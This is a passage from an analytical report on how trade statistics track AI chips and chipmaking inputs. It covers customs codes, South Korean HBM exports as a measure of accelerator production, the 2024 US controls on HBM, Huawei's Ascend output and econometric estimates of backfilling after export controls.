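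The calculation also leaves out exports, although some of the $63 billion of American-made chips go abroad and so don't meet American demand. Miller reports that in 2023 the United States exported more than $11 billion of chips to China, including Hong Kong, and more than $2 billion to South Korea. Adding back only these exports raises the estimate to about $67 billion. Other American chips go to Malaysia or Mexico for packaging and then return, and the calculation subtracts them twice, as American production and again as imports. If chip exports and imports were equal, the estimate would be $157 billion minus $63 billion, or $94 billion. So if Miller is right about how many chips Americans use and make, $50 billion is probably too low.

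His estimate covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and dishwashers, and he made it to inform a debate about tariffs. It doesn't show how many accelerators enter the country inside servers, but it suggests that a study using only the chip codes would miss most of the foreign chips that Americans buy.

### Re-exports, packaging and Taiwan

The country named in a trade record may be only the chip's latest stop. Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam are among the largest sources of American chip imports, according to Miller, although they make few or no chips. Many of these chips are made elsewhere, including in the United States, and go to Southeast Asia or Mexico only for packaging. Vietnam imports more chips than the United States ($48 billion against $40 billion) and later exports most of them as packaged chips or inside phones and other devices. This is less of a problem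 for AI accelerators than for cheaper chips, because so much of the advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan.

Hong Kong causes a different distortion. It is part of China but a separate customs territory, so a Korean chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen counts as an export twice. World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) puts Hong Kong's chip imports in 2024 at $219.3 billion, more than mainland China's $199.8 billion. Hong Kong's factories could use only a tiny part of the chips it imports, so nearly all of them must go somewhere else. About a third of Hong Kong's chip imports came from the mainland. Adding the two import figures to estimate Chinese demand therefore counts many chips twice.

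Repeated border crossings also inflate the world total. World Trade Atlas puts global chip exports in 2024 at $968 billion, about one and a half times Miller's figure of $627 billion for chip sales that year. The two totals don't cover exactly the same products, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless many chips cross several borders.

Data sets can also disagree about where a country's imports come from. Miller finds that Mexico gets 60 per cent of its imported chips from the United States. In the 2024 figures from World Trade Atlas, the American share is under 10 per cent, and Malaysia is the largest source. One possible reason is that American distributors send Asian chips on to Mexico, and some records name the country that shipped the chips while others name the country that made them. Anyone looking for a diversion route would need to know which of the two countries their records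 name.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips but has no line of its own in UN trade data. It is counted under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), which World Trade Atlas lists as the world's largest chip exporter in 2024, with 23.9 per cent of the total, ahead of China and South Korea. Economists usually treat the group's chip exports as Taiwan's, since the rest of the group exports few chips. Taiwan also publishes its own statistics, which de Soyres and colleagues compared with American records.

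### Prices

Most studies of trade use dollar values, which rise when prices go up as well as when countries ship more goods. South Korea's chip exports in April 2026 are an extreme example. TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that they were worth $31.9 billion, 173.5 per cent more than a year earlier, but weighed 3,242 tonnes, 11.9 per cent less. The change in value per kilogram is:

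(1 + 1.735) ÷ (1 − 0.119) = 2.735 ÷ 0.881 ≈ 3.1

A kilogram of Korean chips was therefore worth about three times as much as a year before. Part of the increase came from a shift towards more valuable products, including HBM, but prices also rose for products that hadn't changed. A standard 16-gigabit server memory chip cost $42, up from $6 a year earlier. Anyone who estimates AI chip production from the dollar value of South Korea's memory exports could make a serious mistake, because that value nearly tripled without a similar rise in the number of chips shipped.

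Weight is also an imperfect measure, because a kilogram of HBM is not equivalent to a kilogram of older memory. The number of pieces is more useful where countries record it, as the United States does for GPUs. Dividing value by pieces gives an average price, which gives some indication of whether a shipment contained cheap graphics chips or accelerators. This indication is less reliable when prices change as fast as they did in 2026.

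### Missing and late figures

Statistical offices often withhold a figure that would reveal one company's business, or fold it into a broader category. If a single firm accounts for nearly all the trade under a code, the published total is in effect that firm's sales. A customs code for EUV machines alone, for example, would let competitors regularly track ASML's exports. Inputs with the most concentrated supply can therefore be harder to follow in public statistics, even though inspectors can follow them more easily.

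Delay is a more routine problem. De Soyres and colleagues published their note in February 2026 with data that ended in July 2025. In between, BIS began granting licences for the H20 and opened the H200 to case-by-case review, so the note could not show the effect of either decision. The delay can be much longer for data sets that reconcile the records of many countries. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, used one that ended in 2023. Figures for a single country can arrive sooner. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), published in April, included American imports for January.

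### Three ways to define AI trade

No customs code isolates AI hardware, so economists choose a set of codes that comes close, and their totals differ widely. For the first half of 2025, the Federal Reserve's set gives $272 billion of world trade, and the World Trade Organization's gives $1.92 trillion.

De Soyres and colleagues counted only 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, the codes for servers, baseboards, graphics cards and similar parts. They left out 8542.31 because it contains so many chips unrelated to AI. By their count, trade in these goods rose 65 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and its share of world merchandise trade grew from about 1 per cent in 2018 to about 2 per cent in 2025. Chinese imports surged in early 2025, probably because buyers were stocking up, and fell in the second quarter.

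This count includes office servers and gaming cards but leaves out accelerators shipped as bare chips. It can also count the same hardware twice, for instance when a baseboard goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then enters the United States inside a server. The growth rate is more reliable than the total, because ordinary servers and gaming cards are mature products and are unlikely to account for most of a 65 per cent rise. The three codes are of little use for tracking upstream trade, because they don't cover memory shipped separately, chipmaking tools or materials.

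WTO economists drew up what the *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) calls a "non-exhaustive list of AI-enabling products". Its 100 or so six-digit customs codes include upstream inputs, such as raw silicon and chipmaking machines, as well as servers. PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* reports the result that attracted most attention, that these goods made up 15 per cent of world trade in the first half of 2025 but 43 per cent of its growth.

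Most of this trade is in electronics and machinery and would exist without AI. Moon and colleagues applied a version of the list with 103 goods to older data and found that these goods made up 12.44 per cent of world exports in 2023 and 11.31 per cent in 2007, long before the current demand for AI hardware.

The two counts can be combined to estimate where the growth came from. The WTO's total rose by $310 billion from $1.61 trillion in the first half of 2024, according to Digital Business Africa's *Semiconductors, servers, telecoms*. Trade under the Federal Reserve's three codes rose 65 per cent to $272 billion, an increase of about $107 billion. If all three codes are on the WTO's list and both sources cover the same countries, then 14 per cent of the trade produced about a third of the growth, and the remaining goods on the list grew by about 14 per cent. That is well above the WTO's figure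 of less than 4 per cent for all other goods, but far below the 65 per cent for servers and cards.

Even the size of the WTO's total is uncertain. A WTO (2026) chart shows trade in AI-enabling goods at $2.30 trillion in 2023, $3.43 trillion in 2024 and $4.18 trillion in 2025, but Moon and colleagues put the 2023 total at $2.82 trillion. The WTO's 2024 figure is 49 per cent higher than its own 2023 figure but only 22 per cent higher than theirs. Differences in the underlying data may explain the gap. Until someone reconciles the two 2023 figures, the growth rate for 2024 is unreliable.

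Moon and colleagues put the list to a use that suits it better, which is to compare what countries are good at exporting. They use a standard measure of specialisation:

specialisation = the good's share of the country's exports ÷ the good's share of world exports

A score above 1 counts as a specialisation. If inspection instruments made up 0.4 per cent of a country's exports and 0.1 per cent of the world's, its score would be 4. In 2023 China specialised in 66 of the 103 goods, Japan in 64 and the United States in 53. These counts help show where an upstream supply chain runs. But the export figures behind them include re-exports and goods made from imported parts, so a high count does not mean a country could make the goods without foreign suppliers.

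Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, worked with the ten-digit American customs codes. There are 18,364 codes, too many for one person to sort carefully, so he had a large language model rate each one's relevance to AI as high, medium or low, using information about the industries that use the goods. The model rated 645 codes as high, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). They include cooling equipment, electrical gear and refined copper, which is used in wiring. Waugh argues for including these goods because data centres need them and a list of chip codes would miss them.

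AI-related goods accounted for 23 per cent of American imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown 73 per cent since 2023, while imports of goods unrelated to AI had grown only 3 per cent. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of the AI-related imports, and China supplied less than a tenth.

Horwich also gives the 2025 total as $379 billion, which doesn't fit with the 23 per cent. American goods imports run at well over $3 trillion a year, and 23 per cent of that would be around $700 billion or more. Waugh also calculates that without the AI boom the trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025, which suggests that the larger total is right. If AI-related imports had been only $379 billion, they would have grown by about $160 billion since 2023, too little to have that effect.

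Waugh got similar results when he reworded his instructions to the model and when he matched codes by a simpler method without a model, so the finding does not depend on one prompt. A bigger problem is that any such method has to rate whole codes. Once the model rates refined copper as highly relevant, every shipment of it counts as AI-related, including copper used to wire new houses. Copper imports rose 150 per cent in dollar terms after 2023, and Waugh's method cannot separate the effects of data centres, higher prices and companies buying ahead of tariffs.

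Tariffs may also have widened the gap between the two groups by holding back imports unrelated to AI. Waugh finds that those goods faced an average rate of 12.1 per cent in 2025, against 4.5 per cent for AI-related imports. Tariffs can't be the whole explanation, because the groups began to separate in early 2024, before the new tariffs. Waugh's study is good evidence that the AI boom has changed American trade, but it is less useful for export controls because it covers one country and counts many goods that nobody is trying to restrict.

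### Whether finer codes are coming

The chip industry has complained for years that the HS changes too slowly. In *Semiconductors and the Future of the HS* (2019), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers, asked for faster reviews because new products often outpaced the official definitions.

The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028, after a six-year review. The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* adds 428 six-digit codes, and its main changes concern vaccines, medical supplies, dietary supplements and plastic waste. Electric toothbrushes get their own code because trade in them has grown, according to the WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*. AI accelerators are not among the major changes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists "semiconductors and transducers" among the products whose classification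 the new edition updates. Some chip definitions may therefore change, but the proposal does not announce a separate code for AI chips.

If the 2028 edition does not separate them, the next opportunity will be the following edition, due in 2033 (Freight News, *WCO Council endorses project proposal aimed at enhancing the HS framework*). The U.S. International Trade Commission (2025) has already asked for proposals for that edition.

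National governments can act sooner. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips and needed a way to identify them at the border. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) starts from the same three codes as the Federal Reserve's economists and adds a performance test. The tariff applies to goods with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or within a second, higher range. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, falls in the first range. Importers must declare these goods under an additional code, 9903.79.01. Chips for large American data centres and several other American uses are exempt and have different additional codes. Much of what is declared under 9903.79.01 is therefore probably bound for other countries,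 including the licensed H200s that must pass through the United States before going to China.

This gives American customs officers a much better record of H200 imports than any HS code could. Outside analysts benefit less, because importers still report the value of the goods under the ordinary code, which also covers gaming cards. The performance ranges will also need frequent revision. For example, customs officers would have no reason to separately record a new accelerator with a TPP of 18,000, which falls between the ranges.

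## Memory shipments as a measure of AI chip production

Because customs codes mix accelerators with other goods, some analysts estimate production from shipments of a component. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best candidate. If a packaging plant receives 8 million HBM stacks and each accelerator needs eight, the plant can make at most a million accelerators. The trade data on HBM are unusually good, but the estimate depends on the price of HBM, which buyers and sellers keep private.

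### Why HBM suits the method

*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 per cent of HBM wafer production. Nearly all of their HBM goes into accelerators and similar chips, and each accelerator's design fixes how many stacks of HBM it uses. Nvidia's Blackwell has eight, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Much of the HBM also crosses a border before packaging, from South Korea to TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

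South Korea publishes its trade figures within days of the period they cover. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) reported on 23 November that chip exports for 1–20 November had reached $38.47 billion, and on 1 December The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6b in Nov. on record chip sales* (2026) reported the country's total exports for all of November. These early releases don't separate HBM from other chips, so analysts track HBM using a more detailed customs line for "multi-chip packages", products that hold several chips in one package.

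Korean data can show roughly what each company exports. SK Hynix's main plants are in Icheon and Cheongju, and Samsung's are in Pyeongtaek and several other cities. Aicel, a Korean data platform, adds up the exports from each company's cities.

### The record since 2024

TrendForce's *South Korea's Chip Exports to Taiwan and Vietnam Rise in 2024* (2025) reports that Taiwan's share of Korean chip exports rose from 6.4 per cent in 2020 to 14.5 per cent in the first eleven months of 2024. Memory exports to Taiwan reached $4.26 billion in the first half of 2024, up 225.7 per cent from a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's memory chip exports to Taiwan up 225% in H1*. Korean memory exports to all countries grew 88.7 per cent over the same period. A general recovery in the memory market would have lifted sales everywhere, so the gap is good evidence of a cause specific to Taiwan.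 Market watchers attributed it to SK Hynix, then the only Korean company supplying Nvidia with HBM. The $4.26 billion includes ordinary memory, so it is only an upper limit on the HBM that went to Taiwan.

Monthly export figures can change sharply. Chiang and Strom report in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025* that exports of these packages to Taiwan were worth $994 million that month, 51.1 per cent less than in December, which implies about $2.03 billion for December. Exports from SK Hynix's plants to all countries fell 29.8 per cent to $1.29 billion, but were about twice as high as a year earlier. Exports from Samsung's plants fell 62.3 per cent.

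Some analysts blamed seasonal demand. For Samsung, a likelier cause is the US controls on HBM sales to China, which became binding on 31 December 2024, after Chinese customers had rushed to buy. Samsung itself cited export restrictions as one reason to expect lower HBM sales.

Korean HBM exports were worth 187 per cent more in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026), a monthly collection of trade data from a chip research firm. Exports of other DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose 340 per cent, and all memory exports rose 262 per cent. Using total memory exports as a stand-in for HBM exports would therefore have overstated the growth in HBM exports.

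The Bank of Korea published an analysis of the same trade in November 2026. Im (2026) reports in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* that Taiwan took 50 per cent of the memory SK Hynix exported from Icheon and Cheongju over the past year, and China and Hong Kong took 41 per cent. Yet the United States accounted for 69 per cent of SK Hynix's revenue in 2025, and the bank explains that much of the HBM sent to Taiwan ends up in the United States. SK Hynix's accounts therefore give a better idea of who is paying for the memory than customs records, which show where companies package it.

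### From export value to accelerators

The basic calculation is:

accelerators = export value ÷ (price per stack × stacks per accelerator)

This example assumes that all of the $994 million of multi-chip packages that went to Taiwan in January 2025 was HBM for Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte in its work on HBM, so a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360.

- stacks: $994 million ÷ $360 = 2.76 million
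- accelerators: 2.76 million ÷ 8 = 345,000

Other reasonable-looking prices give very different answers.

| Price per stack | Where the price comes from | Stacks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $143 | Grunewald and Akula's value for a Samsung stockpile | 6.95 million | 870,000 |
| $360 | Epoch AI's $15 per gigabyte | 2.76 million | 345,000 |
| $720 | Twice Epoch AI's price | 1.38 million | 173,000 |

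The highest result, about five times the lowest, is the least believable. Grunewald and Akula say that 7 million stacks were "likely worth over $1 billion", which makes $143 per stack a minimum, and those stacks were mostly an older type than Nvidia was buying. Epoch AI describes even $15 per gigabyte as very conservative. The true number is therefore more likely to be between 173,000 and 345,000 than near 870,000, if the other assumptions hold.

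Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, an average of 375,000 a month, provides a rough check. The middle estimate is close to that average partly by luck, because January was the weakest month for these exports since May 2024 and some of the memory was for other companies' accelerators. The same calculation for December 2024 gives about 706,000. TSMC is unlikely to have halved its output of accelerators from one month to the next, so averaging the exports over several months makes more sense.

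### What else can go wrong

The term "multi-chip package" also covers products that combine DRAM and flash memory for phones. If these made up a fifth of the exports, the middle estimate would fall from 345,000 to 276,000. But Korean export figures leave out Micron, which makes its HBM elsewhere. *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), published by AMRO, a body that monitors East Asian economies, cites a projection that Micron will have 20 to 25 per cent of HBM capacity. Adding a supplier of that size would raise the 345,000 to between 430,000 and 460,000. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

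The number of stacks per accelerator depends on the model. An H200 has six, so the same memory would supply 460,000 H200s instead of 345,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026, which leaves nearly half for other buyers with their own designs. To count accelerators, an analyst has to know how the memory is divided among models, which the export figures don't include.

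An estimate of accelerator production based on HBM imports can be too low when companies draw down their HBM stocks, and will be too high when they build them up. SemiAnalysis found that Taiwan's DRAM stocks fell for twelve consecutive months up to April 2026, after reaching a record in mid-2025.

The memory price rises of 2026 are a bigger problem. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 93 to 98 per cent in the first quarter, according to TrendForce's *South Korea's Chip Exports to China Surge 243% YoY in May* (2026). HBM prices don't necessarily move at the same pace, but even a smaller rise would change the estimate. The 187 per cent growth in the value of HBM exports over the year to April 2026 would mean that Korea shipped 2.9 times as many stacks if prices had stayed the same, but only 1.9 times as many if they had risen by half. Newer stacks also hold more memory and cost more,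 so the value of exports can rise even if the number of accelerators does not.

Finally, packaging is spreading beyond Taiwan. SemiAnalysis reports growing Korean memory exports to Malaysia and the United States, and links the growth to Intel's packaging technology. If Intel takes work from TSMC, a count based on Taiwan alone will show a slowdown that hasn't happened. Adding exports to the other two countries would help, but the count would then include more memory meant for ordinary computers.

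### The December 2024 controls

The same features that make HBM useful for counting accelerators make it a good target for export controls. Memory makers produce it separately and sell it to whoever packages the chip, so a government can block the memory without blocking the processor. Chinese companies were well behind the three main suppliers. HBM also accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula.

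In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the capacity and bandwidth that HBM provides. It warned that such systems could support military and intelligence work, cyber operations and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

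The rule added a new entry, 3A090.c, to the Commerce Control List. The test is a stack's memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

HBM falls under the control if its bandwidth divided by its area is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2E, a generation that was already old in 2024, transfers roughly 400 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres. It scores about 3.6, so the control covers it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), describes a looser limit that covers only memory more advanced than HBM2E. Much of what Chinese companies hurried to buy before the deadline was HBM2E, which fits the stricter reading.

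Chinese companies had plenty of time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US export controls applied to it. American officials had signalled for nine months that the controls were coming, according to Grunewald and Akula. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters didn't have to comply with its HBM controls until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that December, and that Chinese companies obtained 13 million in all.

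Seven million stacks in a month is a large but possible number. Chiang and Strom cite an industry estimate that Samsung supplied just over 2 billion "GB" of HBM in the last quarter of 2024. This must mean gigabits, because 2 billion gigabytes would fill well over 80 million stacks. Two billion gigabits is 250 million gigabytes, or about 16 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. China would then have taken nearly half of Samsung's supply for the quarter in December alone.

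The rule also did not cover memory already attached to a processor. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple chips, so that buyers in China could remove it. Like Patel and colleagues, they think this route closed in 2025, because the companies' revenues returned to normal.

### How far memory limits Chinese accelerators

Huawei makes China's best-known AI accelerators, the Ascend series. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic dies, had become the main limit on Ascend production. They calculated that with enough HBM Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. The Chinese government seemed to agree about the shortage, since in trade talks it asked the United States to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography tools.

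Estimates of how many chips the foreign stockpile could support start from the same 13 million stacks. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so Patel and colleagues estimate 1.6 million chips, assuming every stack ends up in a working 910C. They expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025.

To allow for other buyers and failed chips, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of packaged chips work. It also accounts for the chips Huawei had already made with the stockpile by the end of 2025, about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs.

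- Huawei's share: 80% × 13 million = 10.4 million stacks
- used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million
- left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 working 910Cs

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. It estimates the amount smuggled by dividing unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips by $15 per gigabyte. The estimate for Taiwan uses the same method, and both have the same weakness, since doubling the assumed price would halve the estimated amount of memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling result highly speculative.

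Once the stockpile is gone, China will depend mainly on its own HBM, whose leading producer is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 differ widely.

| Forecast | Chinese HBM in 2026 | Accelerators it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million stacks (CXMT only) | 250,000–300,000 with eight stacks each |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 7 million stacks | 600,000 with eight stacks each |
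| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 1.6 million stacks (implied) | 240,000 with four stacks each (Huawei only) |

Grunewald and Akula write 7 million "dies", but their result follows only if they mean stacks (7 million × 70 per cent ÷ 8 is about 610,000 accelerators). A stack contains several dies, so 7 million dies would supply fewer than 100,000 accelerators.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is close to the forecast by Patel and colleagues, but it is for a different model, the Ascend 950DT, which needs half as many stacks as a 910C. Those chips would use 960,000 stacks. The figure in the table is 1.6 million because it allows for a fifth of chips failing and for Huawei getting three-quarters of China's stack output.

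Much of the disagreement is probably about how quickly CXMT can expand. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

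CXMT planned to begin mass-producing HBM3, a more advanced generation, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. But Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relays a report that technical problems had delayed this to the second half of that year. A forecast that is too high for 2026 may therefore be only a year early.

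A shortage of HBM also doesn't limit the number of accelerators as strictly as it first appears. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a slower kind of memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
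- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

Without the 950PR, the total would be 750,000, which is consistent with the earlier forecast. Patel and colleagues knew that Huawei could use slower memory but considered it unsuitable for leading AI models. But Huawei designed the 950PR to read a user's prompt before the model starts to answer, which requires less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. The chip's bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. An analyst who estimated Huawei's production from its HBM supply would therefore miss half of its accelerators, the ones less suited to generating answers.

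Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the total computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its share could stay at around 1 per cent through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

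Epoch AI expects the reason for the gap to change. It compares the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone to Nvidia's output, and splits the difference into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

This is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. As CXMT expands, Huawei will have less trouble getting memory, but its processors will fall further behind Nvidia's. If Epoch AI is right, controls on HBM will have their greatest effect in the next year or two, and limits on Chinese chipmaking will matter more after that.

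Controls on the machines for making HBM could delay CXMT's expansion, but they have gaps too. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. They also point out that the 2024 rules don't cover tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly through their copper contacts that will probably be important for future HBM. In November 2026 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported that a leading chip conference had accepted a Huawei paper on custom HBM made this way. This suggests that Huawei is working on a step that the controls don't cover, though a conference paper is a long way from mass production.

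## Statistical studies of what controls did to trade

China's imports of chipmaking tools rose after the United States restricted them, but China was also building new chip factories at the time, and the chip market was still recovering from the pandemic. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the controls failed. To find the effect of a control, economists have to estimate what trade would have been without it, usually by comparing goods that the control covers with similar goods that it doesn't.

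*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is one of the broadest studies. It found that American chip exports to China fell after the controls, while other countries' exports of chipmaking tools to China rose by about two-thirds. The researchers think the US controls caused the rise. If so, it may be evidence of backfilling, in which suppliers in countries with looser rules replace the restricted sales.

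### How the comparison works

Bonnet and colleagues used monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They chose 32 six-digit HS codes along the chip production chain: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and other components, and two for wafers and related chemicals. For each of four waves of US controls, they marked the affected codes.

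| Start of controls | Main target | Chip codes affected | Equipment codes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | High-technology goods for military use | 1 | 0 |
| August 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 and similar chips | 5 | 0 |
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and the tools to make them | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023 | Tighter versions of the October 2022 controls | 11 | 5 |

They left out Entity List additions, because customs statistics don't identify the buyer.

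The method is a triple difference. Suppose Japan's sales of a controlled machine double in China and grow by 20 per cent elsewhere. Sales to China have then grown by a factor of 2.0 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 relative to sales elsewhere. Over the same period, Japan's sales of uncontrolled chip goods grow by 30 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere, a relative factor of 1.3 ÷ 1.1 = 1.18. Dividing 1.67 by 1.18 gives 1.41, so the estimated effect of the control is a 41 per cent increase in sales of the machine to China.

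A statistical model makes this comparison for all the countries, products and months at once:

expected exports = e^(β × controlled + baselines)

"Controlled" is 1 for a restricted type of product going to China after the restriction began, and 0 otherwise. The baselines allow for lasting differences between trade routes, changes in each exporter's total sales of a product, and changes in its overall trade with each destination. Bonnet and colleagues estimate β by Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which uses exports in dollars. The estimate can therefore include months in which a country sold nothing, and large trade flows influence it more than small ones.

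The coefficient β becomes a percentage as follows:

percentage change = 100 × (e^β − 1)

For other countries' tool exports β is 0.508. Since e^0.508 is 1.662, the estimated increase is 66.2 per cent.

### What the study found

The ranges in this table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Exports to China | β | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
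| US chips | −0.243 | −21.6% | −39% to 0% |
| US tools | 0.174 | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| Other countries' chips | 0.002 | +0.2% | −12% to +14% |
| Other countries' tools | 0.508 | +66.2% | +38% to +100% |
| EU tools | 0.872 | +139% | +84% to +211% |
| Japanese tools | 0.501 | +65% | +25% to +118% |
| Singaporean tools | 0.662 | +94% | +31% to +186% |
| Taiwanese tools | −0.474 | −38% | −55% to −14% |
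| Taiwanese chips | −0.298 | −26% | −40% to −8% |

The 66.2 per cent increase in tool exports is worth about $11.45 billion a year, which implies that these countries sold China roughly $17 billion of such tools a year before the controls. South Korean and Malaysian tool exports did not change significantly. Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's decline to its close ties with the American chip industry, which make Taiwanese firms more likely to fall under US rules and to follow them.

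The fall in American chip exports is less certain than the rise in tool exports, because its range only just reaches zero. American chip exports to China also began falling in the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls. These exports are a poor measure of trade in AI chips, because Nvidia's accelerators come from Taiwan and the 32 codes leave out accelerator cards and servers.

Bonnet and colleagues also ran the analysis on the logarithm of exports, which gives small trade flows as much weight as large ones. This reduced the estimated increase in other countries' tool exports to 22.7 per cent. They found no significant change in whether countries exported tools to China at all, so the estimate most likely fell because the largest flows grew most.

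To compare the controls with more familiar policies, they convert the results into export taxes:

equivalent tax = −(percentage change in exports) ÷ elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 5, the fall in American chip exports is equivalent to a tax of 21.6 ÷ 5 = 4.3 per cent, or 7.2 per cent using the logarithmic estimate. The rise in other countries' tool exports is equivalent to a subsidy of between 4.5 and 13.2 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 13 to 28 per cent, which doesn't match the calculations.)

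The formula is accurate only for small changes. For a rise of 66.2 per cent, an exact calculation with the same elasticity gives a subsidy of 9.7 per cent, not 13.2. The comparison with a tax is also loose, because a 4 per cent tax would make every chip slightly more expensive, whereas a control can stop sales of a few models without restricting the rest.

### Stockpiling

The timing suggests that stockpiling explains part of the increase. Tool exports from the other countries were slightly lower in the first months after a control and changed little until the seventh, but were about 95 per cent higher in the eighth month and 156 per cent higher in the tenth. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that the growing effect may reflect a lasting change of suppliers.

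For tools first controlled in October 2022, however, the eighth month was around June 2023. Japan had announced its own controls on 31 March, and they took effect on 23 July. Dutch controls followed on 1 September. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to buy that spring and summer, whether or not they planned to change suppliers permanently.

Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, estimated the size of this rush. From April 2023, Dutch tool exports to China were nearly four times as high as his model would otherwise predict, and Japanese exports were about 80 per cent higher than predicted until Japan's controls began. The average price per machine rose significantly for both countries, but the number of machines did not. The rise in dollar value therefore probably overstates how much extra equipment Chinese factories received.

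Tool exports stayed high after the 2023 deadlines, so a rush to beat them can't be the whole explanation. Bonnet and colleagues associate the November 2023 controls with a 74.2 per cent increase, and the October 2022 controls with a 28 per cent increase. Part of the later increase may still be stockpiling, since the Dutch government let ASML ship some machines until the end of 2023 and Chinese buyers had reason to expect further restrictions.

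Bonnet and colleagues accept that fear of Dutch and Japanese controls encouraged Chinese firms to buy. If those firms expected the US government to persuade its allies to adopt controls, American policy caused some of the increase. But buying a machine a year early does not increase the number of machines China eventually owns if the buyer could have bought it later anyway.

### China's factory boom

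A bigger difficulty is that Chinese demand for chipmaking tools was growing for other reasons. China's national chip fund put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase from 2019. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world chip output rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, probably because factories planned years earlier were opening.

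The method removes changes in China's overall demand for imports, but not changes in its demand for particular products. Removing those too would remove the effect of the US controls, because the controls apply to the same products at the same time for every exporter. A Chinese factory boom could therefore look like an effect of the controls.

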